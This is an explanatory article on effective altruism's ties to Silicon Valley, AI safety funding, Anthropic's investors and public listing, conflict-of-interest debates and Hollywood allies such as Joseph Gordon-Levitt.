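# Effective altruist networks in Silicon Valley, Hollywood and AI policy advocacy

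## Effective altruism, AI safety and what counts as a tie

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophical and charitable movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. It began among philosophers at Oxford in 2009, and its first concern was extreme poverty. Over the next decade, many of its leading thinkers came to see advanced AI as one of the most serious dangers to humanity. People connected to the movement now fund AI safety groups, have sat on the boards of AI companies, advise governments and have found allies in film and television. Officials in the Trump administration attack the movement by name. It is fairly easy to establish who knows whom in this network, but much harder to work out what the connections changed.

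### From malaria to AI

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Balliol College, decided in 2009 to give a large part of his income to effective charities. According to Giving What We Can's *Our history*, he found that many friends and colleagues wanted to do something similar, and that November he launched Giving What We Can with his wife, Bernadette Young, and fellow Oxford philosopher William MacAskill. Members pledge at least 10% of their income. Sixty-four people joined within a year, and the organisation now has more than 10,000 members.

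MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, dates the movement's name to 3 December 2011, when seventeen people who were setting up an umbrella charity chose it by vote. He divides effective altruism into an intellectual project, working out how to do the most good with given resources, and a practical one, acting on the results. He provisionally defines "good" as wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. The definition doesn't oblige anyone to give anything, and in a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80% wanted it to exclude any duty of sacrifice. It also doesn't mention AI, so a person can accept all of it and still think the danger from AI is overblown.

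A comparison of two grants illustrates the reasoning. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2021) publishes estimates of what donations achieve and revises them every year. In March 2024 it made grants to the same programme in two places, where the charity Malaria Consortium gives children preventive medicine. In Borno, Nigeria, a full course cost about $6 per child, and GiveWell estimated that the grant would save one life for every $3,500. In Togo a course cost $12, and the estimate was $6,500 per life. At those rates, $1 million saves about 286 lives in Borno and 154 in Togo, so an effective altruist funds Borno first, regardless of any attachment to Togo.

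GiveWell also considers what a donation adds beyond what other people would have funded anyway. In its hypothetical example, a charity can spend its first $1 million on bed nets where malaria is worst and save 200 lives, at $5,000 each. The next $2 million goes to less afflicted areas and saves 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average cost is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the charity has raised the first $1 million pays $8,000. Political influence should be judged the same way. A grant to a think tank, or a film star's signature on a letter, matters only to the extent that it changes the outcome.

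GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates are less precise than they look. On a methods page revised in September 2026, GiveWell (2023) calls them "extremely rough" and says it uses them to find large differences between programmes, not to rank close ones. It compares each programme with giving cash to very poor people. As of May 2026, it funded only programmes it judged at least six times as effective as cash.

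Longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future of humanity is a key moral priority of our time, takes this arithmetic much further. Longtermists argue that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there may be vastly more of them, and that choices made today can affect whether they live and how well. If 10 trillion people could live after us, a project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves 10 million lives in expectation. Saving that many lives at the Borno rate would cost $35 billion. On this reasoning, reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, matters more than almost anything else a donor could work on. The one-in-a-million estimate is the weak point, because nobody has evidence about extinction comparable to the field studies and death rates that GiveWell can use to check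 its guesses.

Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, finds that by 2019 the movement's leading thinkers ranked rogue AI as their top concern. Ord ranked it first in *The Precipice*, and 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers-advice charity, steered people towards working on it. (Justen works at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and discloses that its funders include Coefficient Giving, the largest grantmaker associated with the movement.) Longtermism explains much of this shift historically, but the worry about AI does not depend on it, because someone who expects a catastrophe within a decade or two is worried about people who are already alive.

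Many effective altruists still prioritise poverty. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises answers from about 1,850 people to the 2024 EA Survey, the latest one run by the research group Rethink Priorities. Around 70% rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and around 70% said the same of global health and poverty. On average, respondents would give 35.0% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 36.6% to helping people in the near term, with most of the rest going to animals. The most engaged members leaned further towards the long term, at 38.9% against 29.6%. Global poverty dominated the survey's early years, but AI has risen steadily since it first appeared.

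### Who the adherents are

The same survey is the best available source on who the members are. Of its 2,078 respondents, 68.8% were men and 75% were white, and the average age was 32.4. About 70% placed themselves on the left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right, while 7.3% called themselves libertarian. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, remarks that a group this male, white, young and highly educated is easy to caricature as an out-of-touch elite.

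The respondents volunteered, and nobody knows the true make-up of the movement, so the percentages describe the respondents and only loosely the movement as a whole. Less engaged members probably answered less often. Among highly engaged respondents, 12.8% were pursuing a career in government and policy, compared with 7.2% of the less engaged. Research was a more common path.

### Rationalists, AI safety workers and "doomers"

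Three other names often stand in for effective altruism, and none of them means the same thing.

The rationalists are a community, centred on the San Francisco Bay Area and the website LessWrong, that values clear thinking and avoiding cognitive bias. Justen traces them to a 1990s mailing list of technological optimists called the Extropians, where a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky became known for urging people to pursue superhuman intelligence as fast as possible. He now wants AI development stopped. Plenty of people are both rationalists and effective altruists, but the two groups have quarrelled for years. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who went on to lead the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published a harsh critique of Yudkowsky's institute. Karnofsky later came to take the risk of AI catastrophe seriously, but the two camps now disagree about Anthropic, the AI company that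 former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Many around Yudkowsky think its staff are hypocrites for building the thing they warn against, while many around Coefficient Giving see a cautious company that can set standards for the others.

AI safety is research and advocacy meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, the phrase once referred to more modest problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. It has since become the name of a profession. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill describes a field with its own institutions and momentum, whose student groups are often displacing effective altruist ones on campus. He puts starting pay for technical safety researchers at some employers on the order of $1 million a year, including equity. Pay that high will attract people who have no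 philosophical motive for the work.

"Doomer" is a word used mostly by opponents. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* applied it to members of OpenAI's board who thought AI could destroy humanity, and contrasted them with "accelerationists", at the time of the board's fight with Sam Altman in 2023. The label lumps together people who think extinction is nearly certain and people who think it is possible. It also fits far too many people to identify a movement. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, and hardly any of them can be effective altruists.

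Many people who once called themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. Some think that a niche moral philosophy gets in the way of broad alliances. The name also became a burden after the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's biggest donors. MacAskill reports that some colleagues treat EA as a "legacy movement" that will fade away. The organised movement is not obviously fading, though. *Building sustainable momentum*, the Centre for Effective Altruism's own progress report, shows 20–25% more people engaging with the Centre's programmes in 2025, after declines in the two years before. The retreat from the name makes influence harder to trace, because a researcher may owe a whole career to the movement without ever using the name, or may have used it in 2016 and since stopped believing.

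### Four grades of link

Describing someone as "linked to" effective altruism can mean any of four things, which differ greatly in what they prove.

A declared adherent is someone who has publicly called themselves an effective altruist or held a post in an EA organisation. MacAskill is a clear example. When people say he has moved from EA to AI, he replies that he has not left EA and is doing what its principles suggest. Such a declaration is good evidence of a person's values but poor evidence of what they will do on a particular board or bill, because adherents disagree about policy and about how much AI matters. Someone else's list is no substitute for a declaration. MacAskill quotes a list by Caleb Parikh of AI figures, including Yudkowsky, whom Parikh considers at least "EA-adjacent" because they have posted or commented on the movement's online forum.

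A funding tie is a documented grant, investment or donation between two people or organisations. For example, GiveWell announced that Coefficient Giving had committed to set aside $175 million in 2026 for charities that GiveWell recommends, and Coefficient Giving published its own account of the decision. A grant is evidence that the funder liked the work, but not that the funder dictated it or that the recipient would have thought differently without the money. Here, influence seems to run from GiveWell to Coefficient Giving, because Coefficient Giving follows GiveWell's recommendations and relies on its estimates when crediting past grants with saving more than 100,000 lives. The money is also unrelated to AI, so Coefficient Giving's total spending is not a measure of its spending on AI.

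Marriages, family relations, shared homes and friendships count as personal ties only where someone has documented them. Justen mentions Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. The marriage was a fair reason to ask how Open Philanthropy handled conflicts of interest while he helped run it, but it is not evidence that either spouse shares the other's opinions. Karnofsky himself joined Anthropic in January 2025, and that job is much better evidence of his views than the marriage.

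A coalition partner is anyone who backs the same bill or letter, whether or not they have any link to EA. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a measure that would have punished states for regulating AI. Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren had opposed it from the left, and Senator Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, had opposed it from the right. Their agreement on this provision does not show that they shared a motive, a funder or even a view of AI.

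The case for influence is stronger when one person has several ties, but it still requires showing that those ties changed a decision. Useful evidence would include a change of position after a grant, or a different choice by a similar official without such ties.

Regulatory capture is one of two accusations that recur in arguments about these networks. It occurs when those governed by rules shape them to their own advantage. Opponents of AI regulation make this charge against Anthropic, arguing that talk of safety helps a large company load costs onto start-ups and open-source developers. To prove it, they would need to show both that Anthropic pushed for a rule and that the rule favours it over its rivals. Support alone is not enough, since companies sometimes back rules that cost them money.

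Astroturfing is presenting an organised and funded campaign as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. It is wrong because of this pretence. Almost every campaign has staff and donors, and one that names them openly is not astroturfing, even if it is mistaken or self-interested.

### The factions in 2026

EA is one current within AI safety, and AI safety is one camp among several. Gage, in *The AI Factions*, a field guide from the Higher Ground Institute current to September 2026, and Justen draw broadly similar maps. The main camps look like this:

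| Faction | Main worry | What it tends to want | Associated names |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Loss of control and extinction; lately also job loss and concentrated power | Testing of powerful models; for some, a halt to development | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| AI ethics | Bias, exploited data workers, copyright, energy use | Action on harms that AI does today | Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, the AI Now Institute |
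| Tech Right | Regulation that slows AI down | One national framework in place of state laws | Marc Andreessen, David Sacks |
| MAGA base | Big Tech's power, lost jobs, harm to children and religious values | Freedom for states to regulate | Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene |
| AI populists | The wealth and power of technology companies | A moratorium on data centres, a "token tax" on AI use | Progressive accountability groups |

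The camps use the same words for different things. Gage explains that AI safety people use "safety" to mean preventing extinction, ethics people mean preventing discrimination, and the MAGA base means protecting children, while the Tech Right takes it as a cover for regulatory capture. A politician who promises "AI safety" may therefore have had no contact with effective altruism.

The AI safety camp has grown beyond its founders. Hinton and Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, backed it after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and Justen describes a coalition now much bigger than LessWrong and Open Philanthropy. Its growth irritated the ethics camp, whose members asked why speculative disasters were getting attention that present harms were not. The two camps still compete for lawmakers' time.

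The populists are the newest camp and the least influenced by any theory about AI. Jasmine Sun, whom Qureshi (2026) interviewed in June, traces their rise through protests and votes against data centres. She notes that the anger has occasionally turned violent, as when someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Gage judges that the safety, ethics and populist camps all lack power in the Trump White House, where the Tech Right has money and access.

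## Technology fortunes, grants and the stake in Anthropic

Most private money for AI safety comes from a few people who made fortunes in social media, internet telephony and cryptocurrency. Some of them also invested early in Anthropic, which went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's founders and staff have promised to give away far more than those earlier donors gave. Groups that are supposed to judge AI companies may therefore soon depend on money made from Anthropic.

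### From a Facebook fortune to a grant

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, started a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011 to give away his fortune. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, the couple have given more than $5 billion through the foundation, which has no staff and works closely with Coefficient Giving. Coefficient grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell. It became independent in June 2017, when it was called Open Philanthropy (GiveWell 2017).

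Moskovitz and Tuna supply the money for grants to AI safety groups. A Coefficient employee, known as a grant investigator, studies an organisation and recommends a grant. If Coefficient approves, their foundation pays, and the group hires researchers or policy staff. Much depends on the investigator's opinion, so the investigator's friendships can matter as much as Moskovitz's.

Coefficient Giving defines a conflict of interest as an actual or perceived clash between someone's private interests and their official duties, and it requires investigators to disclose close relationships without being asked. An earlier version of the policy, from Open Philanthropy, listed these as family, romantic partners, close friends, mentors, former employers and anyone who supports the investigator financially. Investigators had to update their lists at least once a year. The policy is based on the assumption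 that investigators will know many of the people they fund, which is hard to avoid in a field this small.

Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report (Pollard, 2026). The share that goes to AI is less certain. The Berlin research group AlgorithmWatch (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's support for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, at $336 million, or about 4% of the $8 billion. This probably understates the AI share, because the figure is older than the total and covers only research, while Coefficient also funds policy work and training. The magazine Compact reports that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave $1.25 billion in 2025, but that figure doesn't measure AI spending.

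Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. This describes Coefficient's largest commitments poorly. Pollard reports that Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026. GiveWell passes its money on to programmes for very poor people. The criticism fits AI safety better, because donors, investigators and grantees there often come from the same circles. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly chapter by Campos and Schiff, cites a criticism of the field as a "near-monoculture" and attributes this partly to the influence of the rationalists.

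### Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and FTX

People who feared AI were helping to finance it well before Anthropic existed. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which became one of the first organisations to work on the danger of extinction from AI. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to MIRI's lead donor, Peter Thiel. Thiel became the first investor in DeepMind, which was also the first company whose stated mission was to build AI as generally capable as people. The introduction is a documented case of a safety network helping an AI company get started, though Hassabis and Legg might well have found another backer.

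Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, is the second major donor. He gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which works quite differently from Coefficient. Several recommenders separately read the applications and estimate how much good the first dollars to each applicant would do and how fast the value of further dollars falls. Software then divides the budget in small steps, sending money wherever each recommender thinks the next dollar would do the most good. The donors see the results and make the final decision. An applicant whom one recommender loves can win a grant even if the others are lukewarm, so applicants don't depend on a single investigator's approval. Tallinn reported that his donations funded about $51 million of grants in 2024.

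Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology. Its largest donors have had little connection to Coefficient. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 for AI safety research grants. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens of a joke cryptocurrency, which the institute valued at about $665 million. That valuation is about twice AlgorithmWatch's figure for all of Open Philanthropy's alignment research. The gift also allowed the institute to campaign without seeking money from Moskovitz or Tallinn.

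Sam Bankman-Fried was briefly the movement's most prominent donor. He chose finance after William MacAskill encouraged him to earn money to give away, and later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its charitable arm launched the Future Fund in February 2022, with MacAskill as an adviser. By September the fund had committed about $160 million, much of it to work on AI and other threats to humanity's long-run future. FTX collapsed in November. Within days the fund's whole team resigned, warning grantees that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its promises. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

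Besides losing promised money, charities faced lawyers for the bankrupt company, who pursued grants already paid because the money might have belonged to FTX's customers. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes organisations that are still wary of a repeat as they wait for Anthropic's money. It also reports that nobody could claw back donations of legitimately earned shares, even if the AI industry crashed. But a crash would stop new gifts, which could be enough to close a group that had hired staff in expectation of them.

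### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, where he served from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025).

Open Philanthropy was giving OpenAI millions of dollars, and Karnofsky, who headed Open Philanthropy, was joining OpenAI's board. The grant page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

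The disclosure was unusually frank, and readers can use it to discount Open Philanthropy's judgement, but they can't tell from it whether an investigator with no such friends would have made the same grant. There was also a respectable argument for the grant that didn't depend on friendship. Open Philanthropy thought advanced AI might be extremely dangerous, and OpenAI was one of the few laboratories trying to build it. On the grant page, Open Philanthropy explained that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership and that the funding was secondary.

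OpenAI's founding backers had announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, so OpenAI would almost certainly have continued without Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year. The money bought Open Philanthropy a voice on the board. It is difficult to establish how much that voice changed, because boards deliberate in private. It evidently didn't keep the Amodeis at OpenAI, since they left and founded a rival with several colleagues in 2021. The board's firing of Sam Altman in 2023 showed that it hadn't settled who should control the company either.

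### Who paid for Anthropic

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* calls the two men the AI safety movement's most influential donors. A year later Bankman-Fried led a much larger round, in which FTX invested $500 million. According to Fortune, FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold that stake in 2024 for $884 million. The proceeds went towards repaying customers, and none went to charity.

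By the spring of 2022, three of the main donors to AI safety had thus invested in Anthropic. Ordinary venture investors would probably have backed the company without them, since its founders had led important work at OpenAI, though the terms might have been less comfortable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company had raised $141 billion by the time it applied to list its shares. The first round was less than 0.1% of that. Early money matters more than its share of the total, because a company that fails in its first year never raises a second round, but Anthropic stopped needing these donors long ago.

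Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day but had fallen to $87.64 by the close on 23 November, which puts the company's value at a little under $1.6 trillion.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to list its shares, describes a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, can appoint a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most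 other matters that go to shareholders.

Mowshowitz finds these arrangements less reassuring. He concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, that they and the employees can together overrule the trust, and that the trust looks suited to good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

### Family ties and the EA label

Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, now its president and board chair, so the marriage is reflected in the company's listing documents. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, finds that Amodei's reported holding of about 241 million shares includes about 264,500 options and stock units belonging to her spouse. At the listing price, those would be worth at most $22 million, about a tenth of 1% of the couple's combined stake, so Karnofsky's financial interest in Anthropic comes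 mainly through his marriage rather than his job.

Karnofsky is a declared effective altruist, but Anthropic distances itself from the movement. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it somewhat outdated. But Émile Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of the movement, writes in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) that Anthropic is "basically an EA organization" and that Dario Amodei was one of the first effective altruists.

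There is some truth to the claim that Anthropic has effective altruist roots, at least for the founders. Pollard recounts a story from Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, about sharing a car with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students. They spent the ride discussing how to investigate thoroughly which charitable causes do the most good, which is close to a definition of effective altruism. But a company with such roots can still behave mainly like other companies, and the ideas Anthropic's founders discussed as students are very little evidence of what most of its about 5,300 employees believe.

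Its announced gifts so far don't look much like effective altruism. Canelakes lists $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits, $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first Bay Area grants went to recipients that included a food bank, a winter shelter and a firefighters' toy programme. No effective altruist would rank a toy programme in one of the world's richest regions above malaria prevention in Borno. (Anthropic has also given $40 million this year to a political group that advocates AI safeguards.)

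### What the founders and staff have promised

Charitable money could come from Anthropic in three ways. The company has given 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the total, to the Public Benefit Fund, which it wholly owns. About half of its employees take part in a donation programme in which Anthropic matches the shares they pledge, three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. The seven co-founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares.

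| Stream | Value at $83 a share | Who decides where it goes | When it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic | No timetable announced |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $66 billion | Employees | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Each founder | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The values are based on estimates that Canelakes takes from *TechCrunch* and the Associated Press, and the first two streams are calculated at the listing price. Most of the money is only promised so far. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled on amounts, dates or recipients. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026),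 but many can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring. Even then, the money may not reach its final recipients for some time, because many donors put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that gives an immediate tax deduction and has no deadline for passing the money on.

Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom Pollard interviewed, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", but he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier donors did.

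According to Lichtenberg, Dario Amodei has already moved about 4.6 million Anthropic shares into donor-advised funds. They are worth roughly $380 million at the listing price, but make up just under 2% of his original holding, compared with his pledge of 80%. He no longer owns those shares but still votes them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two irrevocable agreements that give him the votes of charitable shareholders.

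The founders' special share works similarly. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) explains that a founder keeps a say in how that share votes as long as they retain 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing. All seven could give away 98% of those holdings without losing control. This is good for anyone who trusts the founders, because they can give generously without ceding the company to less scrupulous shareholders. It also means the pledges, however large, wouldn't reduce the founders' power over AI.

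Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives and predicts that it will be one of two main vehicles for new AI wealth, alongside the OpenAI Foundation. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said at a public discussion in July that it might grow a lot, but he didn't expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". Torres predicts that billions will flow into effective altruism. That seems likely, even though plenty will go elsewhere. At least one co-founder, for example, plans to donate to Trump Accounts, the government's savings scheme for children.

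A small fraction of these streams of money would transform AI safety. Five percent of the employees' money would give the field about $3.3 billion, roughly ten times AlgorithmWatch's figure for Open Philanthropy's funding of alignment research.

### The conflict-of-interest objection

Some of the sharpest criticism of these ties comes from people who share the movement's fear of AI. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and calls on "humanists" to take the lead. The article appeared on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, in AI Frontiers, an online magazine launched in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit run by the researcher Dan Hendrycks.

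The objection appears to rest partly on a financial conflict of interest. An AI safety group has to judge whether Anthropic's models are safe, whether the company should slow down, and whether governments should force it to. The group's most likely future funders hold Anthropic shares, either directly or in charitable accounts. A rule that seriously restrained the company would lower its share price and reduce the money they could give. The Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares total about 1.6 billion shares, so each $1 fall in the share price would reduce future giving by about $1.6 billion.

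This can have an effect without anyone giving an instruction. A researcher who hopes for a grant next year may choose a less awkward topic, or describe Anthropic's failings a little more gently than OpenAI's. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now warns about the dangers of AI, made a similar point to The Philadelphia Inquirer. He denied that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but saw a real risk that many are "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much.

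In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Hendrycks argues that many influential people at AI companies are utilitarians, who want to maximise the total wellbeing of all sentient beings. If AIs could one day be far happier and more numerous than people, a strict utilitarian might accept a risk of human extinction to create them. He cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. As evidence of effective altruism's reach, Hendrycks points to the house that Amodei and Karnofsky shared in 2016, Karnofsky's marriage, and MacAskill's former marriage to Amanda Askell, who leads work on the character of Anthropic's models.

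Those relationships are real, but they are weak evidence for Hendrycks's argument. Sharing a house in 2016 doesn't make someone a utilitarian, let alone one who would gamble with human survival. Hendrycks acknowledges that perhaps none of the people he names endorse extinction. Critch's 10% is one researcher's estimate for AI professionals in general, most of whom have no link to effective altruism. Hendrycks also claims that effective altruists at AI companies have preferentially hired fellow utilitarians, which would be serious if true, but he gives no hiring figures.

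His remedy is also drastic. He suggests that once machines can do most AI research, the government could block utilitarian "insider threats" from exerting influence within the companies. This would require officials to decide which moral philosophies disqualify someone from a job.

Hendrycks has ties of his own. In 2023 he became an adviser to Musk's company xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety millions of dollars in 2022 and 2023. Neither fact proves him wrong. The grants are useful evidence about the financial objection because he is attacking the circle that once funded his organisation, though they would be better evidence if he still depended on the money.

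### Recusal, divestment and working from the inside

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is for the person who has it to disclose it and stay out of the decision. Coefficient's disclosure rules make this possible. While at Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky publicly explained that his wife was president of Anthropic and had pledged 80% of her shares in it, and he promised to be highly transparent about the conflict.

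Recusal works well when one investigator out of many is married to a grantee, but much less well when the whole institution has the conflict. If Coefficient comes to manage large sums for Anthropic's founders and staff, even an investigator with no friends at the company will know that next year's budget depends on that money. Only people outside the organisation could then make fully independent decisions about Anthropic.

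Moskovitz and Tuna have gone further than recusal. Pollard reports that a spokesperson told *The New York Times* the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. This addresses the crudest suspicion, that they fund AI safety advocacy to make themselves richer. But if the nonprofit still holds the shares, it has more to give away when Anthropic does well. The couple haven't disclosed which nonprofit it is, so outsiders can't check whether it has kept the shares or which groups it funds. Selling the stake and spreading the proceeds across ordinary investments would have been cleaner. But if the nonprofit has kept the shares, selling would also have given up an enormous gain for charity, which matters to anyone who thinks donations save lives.

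Defenders of the companies' safety staff argue that somebody is going to build advanced AI, so it is better if the builders include people who worry about it. Forlini reports that many effective altruists joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for this reason, believing that the technology could destroy humanity unless someone finds a way to keep it obedient to human instructions and values. On this view, closeness to Anthropic is intended. Daniela Amodei told Fortune (2026) that the company might make choices that seem to conflict with its purely commercial interests, and would be open with investors about this.

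The listing documents are a fair test of that promise, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did poorly. In his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in the filing and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also finds that Anthropic won't slow its development alone, and that its central business plan is to have AI build better AI. Lawyers write such filings to limit legal risk, so a cautious tone is to be expected, but the business plan is harder to excuse that way. Many in the safety movement regard AI that improves itself as the most dangerous step.

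OpenAI is the obvious precedent for the stake in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy paid $30 million and got one board seat, and OpenAI went on to become one of the most aggressive competitors in the industry. A defender of the Anthropic stake can reply that Open Philanthropy never had much leverage at OpenAI, while Anthropic's founders have a majority of the votes.

The public record is mixed on whether the donors and their grantees have held back from criticising Anthropic. Speaking of companies, Berger told Semafor that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", a mild criticism that applies to Anthropic as much as to anyone. When The Philadelphia Inquirer asked about the early investments in Anthropic, Coefficient declined to comment and Tallinn didn't respond.

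The money may have had other effects, but it hasn't generally kept people quiet. Tallinn's actions are more informative than his silence. In March 2023, two years after leading Anthropic's first funding round, he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models, which would have applied to Anthropic too. Mowshowitz published his unflattering verdict on the filing even though he has served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI received money from both Open Philanthropy and Tallinn's fund, and Yudkowsky has argued for years that nobody should be building what Anthropic builds. Jeffrey Ladish, who quit Anthropic's security team in 2022 and founded the research group Palisade, now tells the public that AI might kill everyone.

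Money may still have a subtler effect on opinion. Justen describes two camps, with Yudkowsky's circle hostile to Anthropic and Coefficient's circle friendlier. This fits the idea that money shapes opinion, since the people closest to the shares think best of the company. It fits the reverse equally well, since people who already admired the founders were the most likely to invest in them, marry them or work for them. Nearly all the outspoken critics also formed their views before there was any Anthropic money to lose. A useful check would be to take the groups that start accepting this money in 2027 and compare what they publish about Anthropic before and after, and with what they publish about OpenAI and Google.

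## Tasha McCauley, Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the OpenAI board

Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, was one of the four OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Her husband, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, campaigns for laws to restrain AI companies. The couple are the best-documented link between effective altruism, Silicon Valley and Hollywood, largely because Gordon-Levitt once told an audience of effective altruists how it began.

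### A panel at EA Global

Evidently in 2017, William MacAskill chaired a panel on how to spread effective altruism through the media at EA Global, the movement's main conference series. Gordon-Levitt was on the panel with Julia Galef, a podcaster then working for Open Philanthropy, and A. J. Jacobs, who had written about the movement for *Esquire*. Gordon-Levitt told the audience that he first heard of effective altruism when a friend invited him and his wife to the conference the year before, and that he was "completely taken with it".

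The contrast with his own industry attracted him. People in Hollywood mean well, he said, but they tend to choose causes by emotion and by what makes the best story. Effective altruists wanted to know what would probably do the most good, which he found "incredibly compelling and noble".

He was much less sure that the movement could use the media. Television and the internet, he argued, are a poor place for careful reasoning because they compete for attention and reward whatever is addictive. He asked whether effective altruists should reach their conclusions rationally and then present them emotionally, and whether that would be hypocritical. He advised picking two or three points and repeating them endlessly. He thought the movement would also have to tell human stories, because a general audience wouldn't respond to rational argument.

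MacAskill had heard, but didn't know whether it was true, that the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* had led the US government to spend far more on watching for asteroids. He asked whether films could do the same for AI. Gordon-Levitt said he would love to believe the asteroid story, because it would make his work feel more important, but he suspected that a warning in a film could trivialise a danger as easily as it made people worry about it. He had more faith in showing something good. He thought *Will & Grace*, a sitcom with a gay main character, had probably helped bring about marriage equality laws a decade later, though he didn't know how anyone would measure that.

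MacAskill also asked whether effective altruists should look for allies in Hollywood. Gordon-Levitt said yes, because the new president had increased the appetite there for thoughtful activism. This was the closest the panel came to a plan, but neither of them mentioned a budget, a project or anyone who would carry it out.

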